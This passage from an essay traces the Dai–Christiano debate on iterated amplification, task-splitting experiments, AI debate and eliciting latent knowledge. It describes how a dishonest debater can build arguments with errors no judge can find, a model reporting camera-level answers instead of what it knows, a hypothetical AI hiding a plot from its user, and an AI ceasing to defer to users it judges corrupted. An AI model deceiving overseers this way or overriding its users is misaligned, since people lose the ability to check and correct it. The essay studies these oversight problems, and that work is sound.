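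Such a system would lack a human's built-in understanding of other people. It also couldn't learn values the way people do, through changes to the connections in their brains, because nobody understands that process well enough to copy it. Dai thought the system might therefore be much worse than a person at learning values in the short run.

In the long run, the system has to improve its own method, but it may lack whatever lets people improve theirs. It might make the method worse without noticing, improve it more slowly than it progresses in other fields, or settle on the wrong one. Dai considered the short-run and long-run risks independent, so good early results would be little evidence of how the system would do later.

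Christiano answered that nobody had to use IDA for the long-run problem. The system could admit ignorance or delegate to some other process. He accepted that moral progress might then fall behind other kinds of progress. He wanted an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with its users and act reasonably given its limits. He also asked why values deserved special treatment. An AI might equally lack the human ability to negotiate treaties, write laws or anticipate problems five years ahead, he argued, so there would be thousands of independent risks.

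Dai replied that AI could replace many of those abilities with a few general ones, such as planning, learning from historical data and doing philosophy. Planning only helps if the AI has the right values to plan for, so a failure to learn values would cause many other failures. In response to the proposal about delegating, he said that the system must recognise its ignorance before it can admit it, and must know which process to trust before it can delegate. Otherwise the user has to be wise enough to step in. An overseer who improvised the whole method has no theory for working out where it stops working.

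Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a systematic failure like overconfidence. He argued that an AI that behaved sensibly in the short run would already have to be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence. He made a stronger case when Zhu raised a similar worry, arguing that an AI needs great sophistication to know which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement binding all its future behaviour is important. Simple reasoning about what is irreversible, or what uses up resources, would lead the AI to consult its user.

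Dai's rejoinder is too strong for conspicuous decisions, where knowing when to ask can be much easier than knowing the answer. The merger offer is one such decision, and Dai's imagined AI did ask. The rejoinder is much more persuasive about mistakes that don't look like decisions, such as a method of learning values that gets slightly worse each year. Dai also questioned the simple test itself. When AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood human values, Dai pointed out that impact depends on what someone values. Every action has consequences that nobody can undo, and an AI that is very unsure about values can't tell which ones matter.

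### When the human is the weak point

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, from December 2018, Dai also questioned whether the human's own judgment is reliable. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He had once thought of human failures as rare bugs, but he now thought that people probably behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

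An aligned AI could push people out of that region by accident. It might give them power faster than they can mature morally, or offer them pleasures far more addictive than video games and social media. If it searches for whatever people would like most, it may in effect be searching for an adversarial example. A user might ask for moral arguments and get ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's AIs, and unaligned ones, could do all this on purpose.

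One commenter trusted gut feeling to catch the worst errors, such as a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied with the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved. Dai asked whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if you save it first but never plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. People have no reliable instincts about this from evolution or everyday life. Leaving the game running isn't automatically safe either, since it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai accepted that reflection often goes wrong too, and came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other.

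Christiano replied that humans take part in IDA both as overseers, who teach the AI to reason corrigibly, and as users, whose wishes the AI serves. An overseer with bad judgment can spoil the training, so IDA has to address this by training overseers better or limiting what they see. Neither measure protects the user, and a trained overseer can't take the user's place, because the AI is supposed to find out what the user really wants. To protect users, Christiano suggested research on how values become corrupted, AIs that are better at helping people clarify their wishes, and safer default settings for technologies that could manipulate people.

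The distinction shows which of Dai's worries count directly against IDA. Manipulation threatens both roles, but sudden power and irresistible entertainment mostly threaten users.

Separating the overseer from the user also complicates corrigibility. A commenter noticed that Christiano's essay on corrigibility discusses only one human, who trains the AI, supplies its goals and stays in control. Christiano later pictured the overseer and user as something like a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website. The engineer would ask what the AI should do to be corrigible to a customer, Alice. But Google won't let Alice modify or shut down its AI, so the commenter suggested calling the AI "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". The AI would try to help Alice, but she would have much less control over it than the human in the essay.

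Dai himself proposed a hybrid that would rely on real people only at first. In a companion post that month, he imagined copying some human minds onto a computer and giving them a safe, familiar and supportive virtual world, where no powerful outsider could manipulate them. The AI's final goal would refer to what these people would conclude after long reflection. Simulating them would take too much computation at the start, so developers would give the AI a hint that it can serve the goal for now by learning from real people. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do from the original goal.

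A commenter objected that people in a protected world would judge experiences they had never had. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he let people do it to him. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and Dai added that they could wait until they were ready. Christiano also mentioned other people's concerns that the idealised people might conclude they were in a simulation and change their behaviour, or might favour themselves over the real people they stand for.

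The hybrid is a bigger problem for anyone who wants corrigibility. At some point the AI has to decide that its living users are corrupted and stop deferring to them, and from outside, an AI that was wrong about this would look much the same as one that was right. Dai raised the opposite problem, that an AI that keeps obeying corrupted users is corrigible but unsafe. Christiano's framework allows for an AI that is corrigible to idealised people, but real users would then no longer have the final say.

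### What does "alignment" promise?

Christiano could accept many of these problems as real without counting them as alignment problems. In April 2018 he specified that by alignment he meant "trying to do what the user wants" in the sense philosophers call *de dicto*. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the user wants them can be aligned in this sense even if the user prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to get oranges.

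The difference matters more when the mistake is moral. Suppose an AI runs simulations so detailed that the people in them suffer, and fails to realise that its user would object. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned AI. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because it hides the plot knowing that its user doesn't want it.

Dai was unsure where the boundary between error and misalignment lay. He argued that an AI could get its user's values so badly wrong that nobody would describe it as trying to do what the user wants. He suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this definition didn't cover how the AI would behave on real computers, where its imperfect understanding of people causes the trouble. Christiano had no formal definition of his own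 and expected that one would be easier to find after more progress on the problem.

Dai was more concerned about what readers would think "alignment" covered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had used the word for the whole problem of building advanced AI that has good results. Someone who learned the word there and then read that many people favoured Christiano's approach to alignment would expect it to solve far more than he intended. Christiano said he had adopted the word after an email discussion started by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, and that Dai was the main person he talked to who seemed to endorse the very broad meaning.

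Soon afterwards in the same thread, Christiano listed seven failures that he wouldn't count as alignment problems. In one, an AI gives in to a threat that its user would, on reflection, have wanted it to resist. In another, competitive pressure leads an AI to accept a binding compromise with a rival that people later regret, which is close to Dai's merger scenario from 2016. Zhu replied that he had classified all seven as alignment failures. This is good evidence for Dai's point about confusion, since Zhu knew Christiano's work well and still understood "alignment" differently.

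Shah defended the narrow meaning because it separates an AI's motivation from its competence, and he thought the urgent danger lay in motivation. Dai found the division useful but didn't agree that competence could wait, since it included helping people understand their values and protecting them from manipulation. Christiano conceded that his definition shouldn't have described the excluded problems as much less urgent, because a definition shouldn't set research priorities. He still wanted a separate word for the narrower problem, and suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad one.

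## How has the standing of iterated amplification changed?

In 2017 Dai suspected that IDA's good reputation was partly due to a shortage of critics. He was commenting on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, under a post estimating about a 75% chance that research like Christiano's was more promising than MIRI's. MIRI was working on "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to understand the theory of a safe agent before anyone builds one. Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was less mature. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on IDA who could answer questions about it. Dai feared that each reader was finding a different objection, deciding it wasn't so bad, and never hearing about the others.

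Dai still called Christiano's approach "certainly one of the most promising approaches we currently have". But he had noticed that Christiano had updated a March 2016 post to say that meta-execution now looked like the part furthest from existing machine learning practice and might not be feasible. Dai took this to mean that Christiano had come to see the approach as harder during 2016.

Christiano announced his prize in March 2018 in *Prize for probable problems*. He wrote that many people favoured his vision or something similar, and gave this as a reason to look for fatal problems early. One possibility he listed was that amplification would work only with a much deeper theory of thinking, and would therefore face the same fundamental problems as MIRI.

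MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky (2018), also published objections that spring, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He imagined a large group of people who each work for one day and can learn algebra by the end of it, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If they did it by blindly following a procedure, nobody would know what the whole group was doing, and their good intentions wouldn't affect the result. He was nevertheless excited by the idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person. Christiano replied that exact imitation wasn't plausible and that he wasn't relying on it. He accepted the difficulties as legitimate, but thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and proposed settling that by experiment.

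### Can people split up real tasks?

The toy experiments of 2018 couldn't show whether real tasks can be split, because Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm to split the problems. They argued that splitting a real task wouldn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy, the next model has something to learn from.

The research nonprofit Ought (2020), which had Christiano on its board, tested splitting a task among people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely either true or false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step at a time. A claim passed only if they accepted every step.

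Ought analysed 49 of these trees, with 2,722 judgments. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw the claim alone, 65% with quotes, and 69% with subclaims as well. In the largest trees, the process accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. These results are only weak evidence that splitting helps, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and with other cut-offs the accuracy of the largest trees fell as low as 55%. Ought also could not show that the larger trees did better than the smaller ones.

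One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. Quoted descriptions of the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats" seemed to support it. Other parts of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no short quote could show this. Dai had predicted this kind of loss when he wrote about translators who can't see the whole sentence. Ought hoped that larger trees, and rebuttals that could include explanations as well as quotes, would help.

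Another experiment, *Solving math problems by relay*, had people work on a problem in turns. The groups found the problems difficult, and the organiser couldn't tell whether that was because of the problems, the teams or the software.

The most ambitious test came from an OpenAI team that Christiano co-managed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. At every stage the model could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book.

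During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had just been given, without reading the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. For the final test, the researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

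Errors built up toward the top of the tree, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps. Training on every level gave no clear benefit over training on the first branch alone. Some errors came from missing context. For example, the model summarized a request for the heroine's hand in a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. The researchers also worried that the method could miss themes such as slowly growing resentment, because each clue is too minor to include in a chapter summary. They wrote that splitting tasks "could be fundamentally limiting".

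This is good evidence that people can usefully supervise work on a book they haven't read. But the experiment tested only part of IDA, because a program split up the books and the researchers never trained a model to summarize a book directly.

### An error that neither side can find

Larger trees can only help if somebody can find the mistakes in them. Researchers had hoped to find them through debate, a close relative of IDA. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021) in which two models each propose a destination for a trip and then criticise each other's proposal in front of a human judge.

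A debate can follow one path through an enormous argument and leave the rest unread. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because a model may be able to check reasoning quickly in its own terms, while the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out. The debaters are supposed to use the short version to find their way through the long one.

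Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that this can fail. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. The debater asserts a series of independent subclaims, each of which would probably be true if their answer were right and has about even odds of being true if it's wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is only 1 in 1,024, so both debaters know that at least one is false, but neither knows which.

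Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then likewise say that the proof that the quick test works must contain an error, but that they don't know where.

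A judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and could also fail at a single step. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in a million is wrong, checking a thousand gives only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

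Earlier mathematical results had suggested that debate could verify conclusions whose full arguments were exponentially long, provided a person could understand each step. Those results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters themselves have the resources to verify. They thought this might be an important limit on both debate and IDA.

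The problem is close to Dai's worry about knowledge that people can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano wrote that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience with it, as a translator trusts their sense of a sentence. The problem also makes Dai's question about who corrects the tree harder to answer, because the person giving a wrong answer may not know which part is wrong.

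### Why Christiano turned to other work

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking every step. Christiano was already thinking about the second approach, and it became his main work.

Paul Christiano described the change in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP. By then he was at the Alignment Research Center, and he referred to amplification and debate as techniques he had "worked on in the past". About a year earlier, he had stopped writing code and started working on theory at a whiteboard.

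He said he was rethinking amplification because splitting a question can't recover facts that have to be learned by observation. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing the question into easier ones. A neural network absorbs a huge number of such facts in training. A large enough group of people could in principle learn them too by reading all the training data, but IDA has to split the work into pieces that the model itself can handle. A model may know how tall the tower is without being able to find an article about it and read the answer.

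Christiano proposed an addition, called imitative generalisation, that would give people a reference manual. Training would search for the manual that best helped them predict the data, and they could then use it to answer questions they couldn't answer before. But a manual written in words can't hold everything a network has learned. An image classifier may have learned that a certain curve usually belongs to a book, and a simulation may depend on a billion numbers. Even someone with those numbers might be able to tell where the atoms were but not where the people were.

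This led Christiano to the problem he had spent the previous three to six months on. Suppose a model represents the world in terms of atoms, and its trainers ask whether the people in some future are happy. The model may learn to give the answer that someone watching through a camera would give. If the trainers use its answers to choose a plan, they may get a future with happy people on camera and a disaster everywhere else. Christiano was looking for a training method that would reward the model for answers that match its own representation of the world. One idea was to check that related answers were consistent, for example that a bark made a dog more likely, and then to examine why the model passed the check. None of the versions he described quite worked. The Alignment Research Center published a description of the problem that month under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

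Christiano hadn't rejected the ideas behind IDA, and he was still very interested in having AI systems help people judge increasingly difficult work, with each generation helping to train the next. But he no longer expected splitting up tasks to be enough. Dai had started from what people know but can't explain, while Christiano was now concerned with what a model knows but its trainers don't. Neither kind of knowledge comes in steps that someone can pass on.

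### What the labs kept

In 2018 a commenter on Christiano's prize announcement worried that IDA would be too tempting, because the high-bandwidth version looks plausibly safe and a government trying to win a war or keep up economically might dismiss the remaining problems as esoteric.

By March 2024 Dai was describing nearly the opposite situation. In a short LessWrong post, he observed that labs were building AI to do work that is hard for people to oversee, such as answering questions about a million tokens of text, without deploying IDA or debate. The hopeful explanation was that ordinary human feedback on a limited set of cases carries over well to cases nobody can check. Alternatively, developers hadn't invested enough in better oversight, or the methods were unworkable or too expensive. Both the hopeful and the worrying explanations could be partly right, since a model can answer well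 most of the time and still make errors that its trainers can't see. A model that can read a whole novel at once no longer needs a program to split it up, but its summary is still hard to check for a person who hasn't read the novel.

No leading lab appears to train its main models with the full loop of amplification and distillation, though labs disclose only part of how they train. The idea that AI should help people judge AI has lasted. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a research agenda built on debates between AIs with a human moderator. The hope is that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will at some point have fully understood why it is correct. Bowman traced the agenda to the original proposal for debate, which Christiano co-wrote.

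The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also presents debate as a way to amplify human judgment, and has worked on versions that split a problem into simpler ones. In June 2025, its researchers and their collaborators published a method designed to handle arguments whose errors nobody can find. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its estimate as too high or too low. The process repeats with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

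The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, so it doesn't need to find the error. If the prover has built an argument with a flaw that even the prover can't locate, its guesses about the estimates will be no better than chance, and it will get almost no reward for lying.

The guarantee for honest arguments is weaker because it requires them to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. An argument based on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a long proof in which every step has to be right usually isn't. The honest physics arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were often closer to such a proof. The method therefore gives good theoretical protection against a dishonest prover, but an honest one may still have no way to win. When the researchers published the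 method, they had not yet designed a practical way to train models with it.

In November 2025, someone asked Dai whether anyone outside MIRI's circle had made progress on the problems he had tried to make clear. He answered that not a lot came to mind. He wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with IDA and come up with attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".
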